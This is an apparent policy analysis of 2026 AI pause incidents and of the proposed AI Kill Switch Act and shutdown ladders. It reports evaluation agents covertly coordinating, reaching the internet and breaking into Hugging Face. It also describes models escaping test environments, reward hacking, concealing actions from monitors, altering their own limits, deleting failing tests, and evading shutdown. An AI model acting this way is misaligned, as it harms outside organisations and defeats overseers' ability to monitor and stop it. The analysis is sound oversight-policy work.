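OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended. The danger had started much earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other notes on an internal system since 12 May, and by 26 May they had used that system to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

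On 27 June a security alert went off. The responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and understood that agents were exchanging messages and using the internal system to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

A week later the agents' activity crashed the system. After finding that agents had taken administrator control of it, staff took it offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July.

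Each chance failed for a different reason. In May, people saw the danger, but the news didn't reach anyone who acted on it. June was a clear miss, because responders had the evidence but set the threshold too high. In July, OpenAI halted but restarted before the leaders of the response knew about the agents' notes or understood what they meant. The June responders had known about the notes, so the July restart illustrates Paté-Cornell's point that a warning is useless unless somebody passes it on.

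OpenAI connected the problem to the attack 55 days after the agents first reached the internet and 23 days after the June alert. A faster shutdown mechanism would not have shortened either delay.

Carrying out the halt also took time. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations within hours, but it took longer to stop the research model behind most of the attack. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that model's family. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had found later.

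Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed warnings in May and June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". That admission is probably reliable because it embarrasses the company, but outsiders can't tell whether there were other signals.

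Anthropic took even longer to detect its own incidents. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, it began checking its past cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents and stopped all such evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

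Finding the incidents took about a day once somebody looked. Checking more often is therefore an obvious improvement, but incidents are so rare that even a monitor with a low error rate could raise mostly false alarms. Of the 141,006 runs Anthropic checked, only six were involved in the break-ins, or about one in 23,500. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms, and no company could stop all its evaluations for each one.

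### Halting one task at a time

Both companies responded by making the smallest halts the easiest to trigger. Anthropic built a classifier to detect a model trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends that task and alerts a person, so a false alarm stops only one task.

OpenAI adopted a rule that comes very close to a hair-trigger design. It aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The responders of 27 June apparently wanted a reason before stopping the evaluation, but this rule would have required them to justify letting it continue.

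The rule still allows for confirmation but sets a deadline for it. An hour would probably have been quick enough in July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that the agents took up to 13 hours to gain administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this attack, so a different kind of escape would be a harder test. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

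By November OpenAI could also carry out a halt much faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central service that gives every research job an identity number. The software running a model needs this service's permission before it produces an answer. If someone withdraws permission, the model stops within 35 seconds. Another model, which monitors training, can also order the stop without waiting for a person.

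Like the chips Nitzberg proposed, Control Room can cause accidental halts if it fails, and OpenAI has accepted that risk in its frontier research. In return, the shutdown itself now takes almost none of the activation time, which leaves nearly all of it for checking the evidence.

### September's eleven days

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring caught the model after it had contacted an outside chatbot. The company resumed training on 1 October, which puts the start of the 11-day pause at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably a misprint for the 20th. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training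 of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents that had been probing government websites, so OpenAI may have had more than one reason.

The September incident looks minor on its own, but OpenAI used the pause to test whether teams of agents could escape from its research systems. They succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws and moving between systems until they reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and cut frontier training off from the internet. It said it had found no route out that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

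A search as thorough as the one that made these discoveries might have found serious flaws in any developer's systems in any month. If so, the discoveries are little evidence of whether the September incident was a good trigger. They seem to justify the pause, but they are a better argument for running such searches regularly, without waiting for an alarm.

The public learned late of both the start and the end of this pause. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) carried the announcement on 27 September, when the pause was already a week old. OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, 22 days after the fact, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those 22 days, a rival that had slowed down to match OpenAI would have been matching a pause that had already ended.

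The expense and delay are just as hard to judge from outside. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" after the July attack but gave no figure. The delay to customers is a little clearer. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company later said it had wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers got a new model between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned.

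### No false alarms, which may be a bad sign

None of these pauses has proved to be a false alarm. The July attack was real. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems, though a configuration mistake made it easy. The long-running model did get around its restrictions, though how much that mattered is debatable. The warnings about September and GPT-6.1 remain ambiguous, because nobody can say what would have happened if OpenAI had carried on.

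Under the one-shot rule, most halts should be false alarms when a miss would be catastrophic. OpenAI had no known false alarms and ignored at least one clear warning, which suggests that its threshold for pausing was too high, at least until July. The evidence is thin, because there were few pauses and a company has little reason to publicise one that turned out to be needless.

False alarms were a problem at a lower level, among the people who check individual warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring the company was creating environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to rule on every flag. The reviewers may have been overworked, or earlier false alarms may have made them sceptical. Anthropic is now making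 flags harder to dismiss and trying to make them more accurate. If accuracy doesn't improve, making flags harder to dismiss would mostly give the reviewers more work.

### Stopping before anything went wrong

Most of the pauses came after harm had occurred, so they provide little evidence of how well a company can judge early signs. There are a few exceptions. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, so it discarded three days of training and went back to an earlier saved copy. In April, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and fixed those before using them again.

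Weak evidence can justify a three-day rollback, but Anthropic had a stronger reason for the month-long freeze. It had also discovered that some training runs were accidentally teaching models in a way that might lead them to hide their reasoning.

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because preliminary evidence suggested that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September, after 25 more days of testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. The company's own tests thus confirmed the early warning, and it could run them because the pause had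 left the model intact.

Anthropic tried to find out what its freeze might have prevented. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Several of Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

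A successful halt leaves no evidence that it was needed. Researchers can cleverly get round this by deliberately building the dangerous model in isolation and seeing whether the fear was reasonable. But Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws, whereas only a little over a tenth of its normal mix had problems. The experiment therefore shows that flawed environments can make a model dangerous, but it does not show how dangerous the real model would have become without the freeze. The freeze did not solve everything either, as Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that seen in the July incidents.

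On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, and longer if safety work was not far enough along by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model can help build its successors.

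A fixed 14-day wait for each new model can't be a false alarm, because it doesn't depend on a warning. It always leaves two weeks for testing, so nobody has to decide on the first day's evidence. If AI ever did pack a year of progress into five weeks, the wait would slow it considerably. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter period to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days before. Smaller-scale research continued throughout, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and this research will make up some of the lost time.

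### What repetition did to support

The companies that had paused became more supportive of pausing. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks, so its pause was probably already under way when it made that statement. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading developer to disclose such a pause.

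In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". By late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted a limit on the most powerful systems until people could reliably control them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

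Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The executives therefore mostly agreed that a company should sometimes pause its own work, but disagreed about whether its competitors should have to pause too.

This growing support is not evidence against compliance decay, because none of these alarms had proved false. Support for stock-market halts grew in a similar way in March 2020, when doubters began to favor them after several halts in a real crisis. The companies also chose when to pause and for how long, and they kept selling their existing models. Axios wrote in August that "neither is stopping." Support might not last if someone else imposed a long halt for a danger that never appeared.

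The US administration rejected a general slowdown, although it had been willing to stop particular models in June. On 26 September, during OpenAI's second pause, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. Some members of Congress wanted a firmer power to halt AI and introduced a bill after the July attack.

Some observers doubted that the pauses were about safety. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, quotes online commenters who saw OpenAI's August pause as marketing, or who worried that "paused for safety" would become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed. Its revenue had grown 18% in a quarter, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Financial pressure like this gives a company a reason to avoid expensive pauses, but also a reason to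 present other delays as safety measures. If rivals come to believe that a company is doing this, a genuine pause won't persuade them to slow down.

Outside inspectors could settle some of these doubts. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, and later that month METR and Redwood reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Inspectors can confirm that a pause happened and that the reasons for it were real, but they can't make a company pause. Anthropic had pledged to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor.

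Exame reports that by late November, staff at both companies were debating whether to keep some new models in-house or stop training more advanced ones, though neither company had decided to do either for all its models. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a ban on public releases would not have prevented it. Amodei now wants the law to require risk assessments before each new model is trained and before it is used internally, because he doubts that voluntary measures will bind every developer.

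## The AI Kill Switch Act and how it sets the trigger

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a standing power to order a halt. In June 2026, US officials had to use an export rule to stop Anthropic's models, and the voluntary pauses that followed lasted only as long as the companies chose. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

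The bill text that Lieu posted is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents. The break-in may have hurried the bill's introduction, but it can hardly have shaped the wording. The dates therefore suggest that the bill is not a knee-jerk reaction to the break-in, a concern reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). A press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presents the bill as an answer to both the break-in and the problems behind the June order, but the bill's wording fits neither case well.

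### Who has to keep a switch

The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power (at US cloud prices), offer that system to outsiders, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year through the department's cybersecurity agency.

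Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that officials would get no direct access to developers' servers. The company would carry out any order itself, as Anthropic did in June.

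The bill appears not to cover a model that a company uses only in-house, because the company doesn't offer it to anyone. The listed actions also don't include stopping training. The Secretary might try to order that anyway, since the list is not exhaustive, but a company could reasonably challenge the order. These are large gaps, because the case for a hair-trigger halt is strongest for training and in-house research.

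The revenue test may also exempt new models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "technology" means a particular model, the bill would not have covered Fable until 2027. If it means the whole Claude product line, Fable would have been covered from its first day, provided the line had earned enough. The Secretary could settle this by rule, and probably should, since people have had the least time to test new models.

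### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could order a halt after determining that any one of four kinds of "covered incident" has occurred. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but not to get their agreement.

| Incident | Minimum harm | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None | False alarm |
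| The system does something unintended that causes deaths or economic damage | 10 deaths or $100 million | Halt comes too late |
| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | False alarm |
| The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend ("loss of control") | None | False alarm |

The requirement of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage is the easiest to understand, but it is a very slow trigger. Officials would have to wait for the harm, add it up and show that the AI system caused it. If a model gave subtly bad advice in hundreds of hospitals, that could take months, and a halt would then prevent only later deaths.

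The other three kinds of incident can occur much earlier, but the Act defines them loosely. The clause on shutdown instructions does not specify who or what must interfere. Data centres commonly run software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly. If an engineer shut a model down and this software restarted it, the Secretary could arguably find interference even though the model had done nothing.

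Concealment can be harmless, and it may not be clear whether it was deliberate. Suppose a monitor reads the summaries an AI agent writes of its own work, and the agent leaves out a failed command. The agent may have hidden the command from the monitor, or it may just have written a poor summary.

The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system that ignores instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights without permission. These examples are serious, but the definition isn't limited to them. A coding assistant told to fix a failing test sometimes deletes the test instead. One could call that an unintended goal (making the failure message disappear) or an ordinary mistake.

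The Institute for Security and Technology's warning signs, all of which have already appeared somewhere, raised the same difficulty. The bill overlaps with them on deception and resistance to shutdown, though it excludes anything that happens in structured testing. That exclusion removes the laboratory examples but not those from products in use.

The bill also doesn't say how sure the Secretary must be that the danger it defines is present. One Secretary could wait for near-certainty while another acted on a single odd log entry, and both could claim to be following the law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint about the June order as enormous power without a coherent framework for when or by what standard to use it. The bill gives some guidance on when to act, but little on what standard to apply.

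The bill's supporters describe a narrower power than its text grants. Lieu's office says the Secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the word "catastrophic" does not appear in the bill. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the government could act on a credible risk of such harm. Under the text, the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, however small. The bill restrains the Secretary by requiring any order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

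### A serious incident and a trivial one

Suppose a company retests a model it already sells to dozens of electricity suppliers. In a sealed copy of one supplier's network, the model disables its monitor, copies its own weights to another machine and prepares to cut the power. It does this in nine out of ten runs. The company wants to keep selling the model while it investigates.

The Secretary could not yet order a halt, because everything happened in structured testing, which the Act does not count as an incident. But the Secretary could still use the test results as evidence when judging a real-world incident. If an unexplained gap appeared in a real supplier's logs the next day, the test results would make concealment a much more likely explanation than a fault, and the Secretary could reasonably order a shutdown in response.

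Suppose an office agent is converting old spreadsheets overnight. Its operator has limited it to two hours. The agent changes the limit to four, finishes the job and doesn't mention the change in its summary. The operator notices in the morning and is mildly annoyed.

This could count as a covered incident, because the agent changed an operational rule without permission and arguably concealed the change. The company could respond that the agent pursued exactly the goal it was given, but by a forbidden method. That is a good defense against a claim of loss of control, but it doesn't address the concealment. Proportionality should rule out a shutdown, though the Secretary could still order a lesser measure.

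The company would also have to report the incident, and there could be many small ones. As a hypothetical example, if one task in a million went wrong like this and a company's agents did ten million tasks a day, it would have to send the government ten reports a day. Officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may start to skim them and overlook a serious one.

The text therefore excludes a danger that most people would want to stop and covers one that hardly anybody would. Without the testing exclusion, however, a bad test result could take a model off the market, which would give companies a motive to test less or to avoid the most revealing tests. Congress could instead let a sufficiently alarming result trigger a small restriction or an independent repeat of the test, so that companies would have less to fear from testing honestly.

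The two real cases also fit the bill's trigger badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside an evaluation and used a model that OpenAI had not released. Officials could argue that the testing stopped being "controlled" when the agents got out, so the break-in happened outside controlled testing. That seems a fair reading, but the unreleased model would still be a problem. In the June case, Amazon's researchers, not the model, got round the safeguards while testing Fable. The Commerce Department would probably still have needed its export letter, and nothing in the bill would stop a government from using such letters if it found the new trigger too strict.

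### Hearing about it in time

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. The European Union's voluntary code allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and California requires a report within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The Secretary could issue an order within minutes of learning about an incident, but might not learn about it until two weeks after the company does.

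The order power may also encourage companies to use all the time they have to report, because a report gives the Secretary grounds for a halt. Under the bill, officials setting a fine must consider whether the company voluntarily disclosed its violation, but disclosing an incident early does not protect a company from an order. A shorter deadline, at least for incidents that threaten life, would speed up the process without lowering the threshold.

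### Undoing a mistaken order

A company that thought an order was wrong would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

The official who gave the order would also hear the first appeal. Tyler's research on why people obey the law suggests that companies would accept an unwelcome order more readily once somebody neutral had heard their case. The bill provides for notice and a hearing before the government fines a company, but not before or soon after a halt, even though a halt could cost the company far more.

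Treating silence as refusal at least means the company has a decision within a week. But it also lets the Secretary reject a petition without answering the company's evidence, which would leave judges with less reasoning to examine. The most useful tests of the model may also take longer than the 48-hour limit, and the bill doesn't provide for a second petition if those tests show the model to be safe.

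The court can be independent, but it is unlikely to rule quickly, since the bill sets no deadline. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and nothing in the bill clearly prevents this. But judges may hesitate to do so if the government tells them the model could kill people.

A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the model did). This should make mistaken orders easier to identify, because engineers could test whether the fear was justified. Officials would verify compliance through audits or inspections, but the bill doesn't require anyone to use the preserved model to check whether the order was right.

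Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so defying an order could cost it nearly 15 times that revenue. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from one system would take in more each day than the maximum fine, so the fine alone might not make it stop. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

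### What an expiry date would change

Orders under the bill do not expire automatically. A model would stay off until the Secretary or a court decided otherwise, whereas a stock exchange that halts trading after a 7% fall normally reopens 15 minutes later.

Suppose officials issued ten orders over several years against companies of the smallest size covered, and nine were false alarms. If each false halt lasted 120 days, roughly the time needed to file and win a court case, the companies would lose about $1.5 billion in revenue. If each order expired after 14 days, they would lose about $170 million. Shorter halts would also reduce customers' losses, which these figures exclude. Because false alarms would cost much less, officials could justify acting on weaker evidence.

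If a halt was justified, an expiry date would let the model come back when officials failed to renew the order, perhaps because they were still arguing about the evidence. A model that can recognise a test might also behave well for 14 days. Congress could limit this risk by letting the Secretary renew an order, but only with evidence gathered since it began. It could also reserve the short expiry for incidents that hurt nobody, since it seems reasonable to keep a system off after ten deaths until somebody has shown that it is safe.

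Requiring the government to publish its reasons would also reduce the harm from a false alarm. The bill already requires the Secretary to send Congress a report on each order, covering the finding behind it, the actions ordered and the company concerned. But it sets no deadline and doesn't require publication, and it exempts the company's confidential submissions from freedom-of-information requests. In June, the government didn't disclose its evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the halt had been a mistake. Published reasons would let other experts find errors sooner. They would also show other companies what behaviour to avoid, so they would have less reason to block harmless requests just to be safe.

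Judging by the tornado survey by Trainor and colleagues, publishing the reasons for a halt might do less to improve compliance. A company that had lost a month's revenue might be no more forgiving after learning why. Some reasons would also reveal how to get around a model's safeguards, but the Secretary could publish those after engineers had fixed the flaw.

### Smaller steps before a shutdown

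The bill directs the Secretary to consider requiring a range of measures matched to the severity and immediacy of the risk. A company might have to slow the model down, restrict who can use it, reduce its computing power or disable one ability. It might also have to suspend the model or shut it down, and move customers who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

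These measures would apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, whereas an emergency order requires that an incident has occurred. Matching mild measures to weak evidence is sensible. But Lieu's office says the bill would establish this scheme, when the bill only requires the Secretary to *consider* it. The passage also covers what companies must be *able* to do, and doesn't clearly let the Secretary compel them to do it before an incident.

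Moving customers to an earlier version is probably the most useful measure on the list. Allied politicians complained in June that hospitals and companies had lost a tool they relied on, and a backup would have reduced that harm. It would also make officials less reluctant to order a halt when one was needed. But AI companies would have to keep old models running and test them with customers' software, or the change could cause failures.

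Slowing a model is less reliable. It helps against an agent that sends millions of messages, but an agent that has stolen a password needs very little computing power to use it. Officials who chose a mild measure because the evidence was weak could do almost nothing to reduce a real danger. The measure should suit the type of danger as well as its probability.

### Who should hold the switch

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The rival proposals differ most on who would use it.

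The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch on any advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September. This required every senator's consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could mean further delay.

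Paul's objection is weaker against the House bill, because few medical programs meet its tests for computing power and revenue. But a prescription checker built on a covered model could still stop working when the model did.

The advantage of leaving the decision with the companies is that they can read their own logs, so they can act sooner and on better evidence than an official in Washington. But they also bear the losses from stopping, which encourages them to wait. OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation in June, and a legal duty to have a switch would not have changed that advice. Under the House bill, a company could still stop its own model at any time, but the government could overrule a decision to carry on.

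The government could misuse the Act. Its clauses are so loose that a Secretary who disliked a company could probably find a covered incident in its logs. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the measure was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. Nobody can test this prediction yet, but a company's main protection against misuse would be a court case that might last months.

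Thierer also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and stop competing to do better. That could happen, although OpenAI built a 35-second shutdown system without such a law. A minimum standard would matter most for companies that have built nothing comparable. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that dependable shutdown systems let developers move faster because customers trust them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said society "might want to eventually pass rules around" kill switches, according to USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*.

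California is moving more slowly. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to study how to encourage or require developers to build emergency shutdowns, according to the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). If the study led to a state shutdown power alongside a federal one, either government could halt the same model. That would reduce missed emergencies but increase false alarms.

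None of the bills in Congress had become law by the start of December 2026. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites Senate bill 5417 and a bill by Representative Kean among the recent proposals. Lieu's House bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. He wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it isn't, he will have to reintroduce it.

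The Act's prospects may improve after that. Democrats won both houses in November and elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Moran will help lead a new cross-party AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. Its assessments might provide a second opinion on a halt, though one from politicians. But President Trump opposes a general slowdown. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also says divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain.

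### When the company can't or won't stop

The bill mostly speeds up the decision, which is one of the three parts of activation time. It relies on the company being able to carry out the order. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imaginary AI system that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked its controllers out. The company's switch might then be useless, and officials would have to find another way to stop the machines.

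*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the options in steps, each generally blunter and more disruptive than the one before.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | It has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
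| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to cut it off | Internet and data-centre companies | Officials miss a connection, or lack clear legal power |
| 6 | Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

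The House bill deals mainly with the second and third steps. Colgan and colleagues focused most on the sixth and found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If private companies refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court. Even a valid order might not shut down a data centre at once, because backup power could keep it running, as happened in two recent events that cut data centres off from the grid.

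Execution time therefore depends largely on who cooperates. Anthropic took less than five hours in June, and OpenAI's newest system takes 35 seconds, but a contested order could take as long as a court needs to rule on it. Skipping a confirmation would save a few hours on the decision but raise the risk of a false alarm, which would not be worthwhile if execution then took days. Officials could save more time, without making the decision less accurate, by settling the legal questions and finding out beforehand how each data centre's backup power works.

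Another gap appears in one of the paper's scenarios, where a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends its owner false logs. The House bill may cover the developer, but the developer has no control over this copy, and the firm that controls it probably earns far less than $500 million from it. The Secretary could rewrite the definitions, but that takes a new rule, and the agent would continue operating in the meantime.

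Colgan and colleagues also warn that a capable system could cause several failures at once by deceiving its operators, falsifying the monitoring or taking over the computers that carry out the shutdown. The ladder's steps would then be much less independent than they look. Colgan and colleagues consider only systems that can't quickly move elsewhere, and acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to stop those that can.

 

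Feldgoise and colleagues would have officials fit the response to the incident rather than follow a fixed sequence of escalating measures. Officials would ask where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that mechanism and how to tell whether it worked. Blocking a few internet addresses might stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its owner's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. This approach should make false alarms less disruptive, but officials may not have the information it requires in the first hour. Also, the company that controls the least disruptive mechanism may be a cloud or network provider that the House bill doesn't cover.

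Stopping one developer's model may not stop an agent that uses it. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", a small program that gives the model its memory and instructions. If the harness loses access to one company's model, it can switch to another's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

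A guarantee is a very high standard, though. An agent that relied on one model's exceptional hacking ability would be less dangerous without that model, and other companies could suspend the accounts it tried to use. But those companies would have to learn about the agent in time, and the House bill allows orders only against the company whose system was involved in the incident. If the agent moved to a rival's model, the Secretary would need to determine that a new covered incident had occurred before ordering the rival to act.

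## Pausing every developer when one model fails a test

Stopping one company may not help much if the danger is an ability that every leading model is about to acquire. In *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research institute), Alaga and Schuett proposed that all frontier developers stop related work whenever one of their models fails a test for dangerous abilities. A company that stopped would be at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to stop too, but one mistaken test result could then halt that work at every frontier developer.

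### Five steps and four versions

The scheme starts with tests of whether a frontier model can, for example, find software flaws or help somebody develop a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, keeps them off the market, restricts access to any similar models already on sale and holds back related research. When the other developers learn of the failure, they stop their own similar work. Engineers then isolate the model, find out why it failed and add safeguards. Work resumes only once the model meets a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett think should perhaps be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

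The proposal doesn't specify what score counts as a failure or what makes two models "similar". The definition of similarity matters as much as the failing score because it determines how many companies a false alarm stops. If similarity means having the same architecture, a rival could change its design slightly and carry on. If it means using a similar amount of computing power, one failure would stop nearly every frontier model.

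The scheme comes in four versions.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement among developers | Outside auditor | The other developers, through contract penalties | Developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
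| Legal requirement | Outside auditor | Regulator | Regulator |

Alaga and Schuett see the voluntary version as a stopgap. They think the shared auditor offers the best balance between what would be useful and what companies might accept, and they want a legal requirement eventually. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a company should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous abilities. But that question was about pausing development in general, so it doesn't show that the experts would support stopping a company because of a rival's test result.

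Something close to a voluntary version of this pause happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to stop its own cybersecurity evaluations and uncover three break-ins. One company's failure can therefore be good evidence about another's systems. However, Anthropic was responding to a real attack, which is much stronger evidence than a test score, and it stopped only those evaluations.

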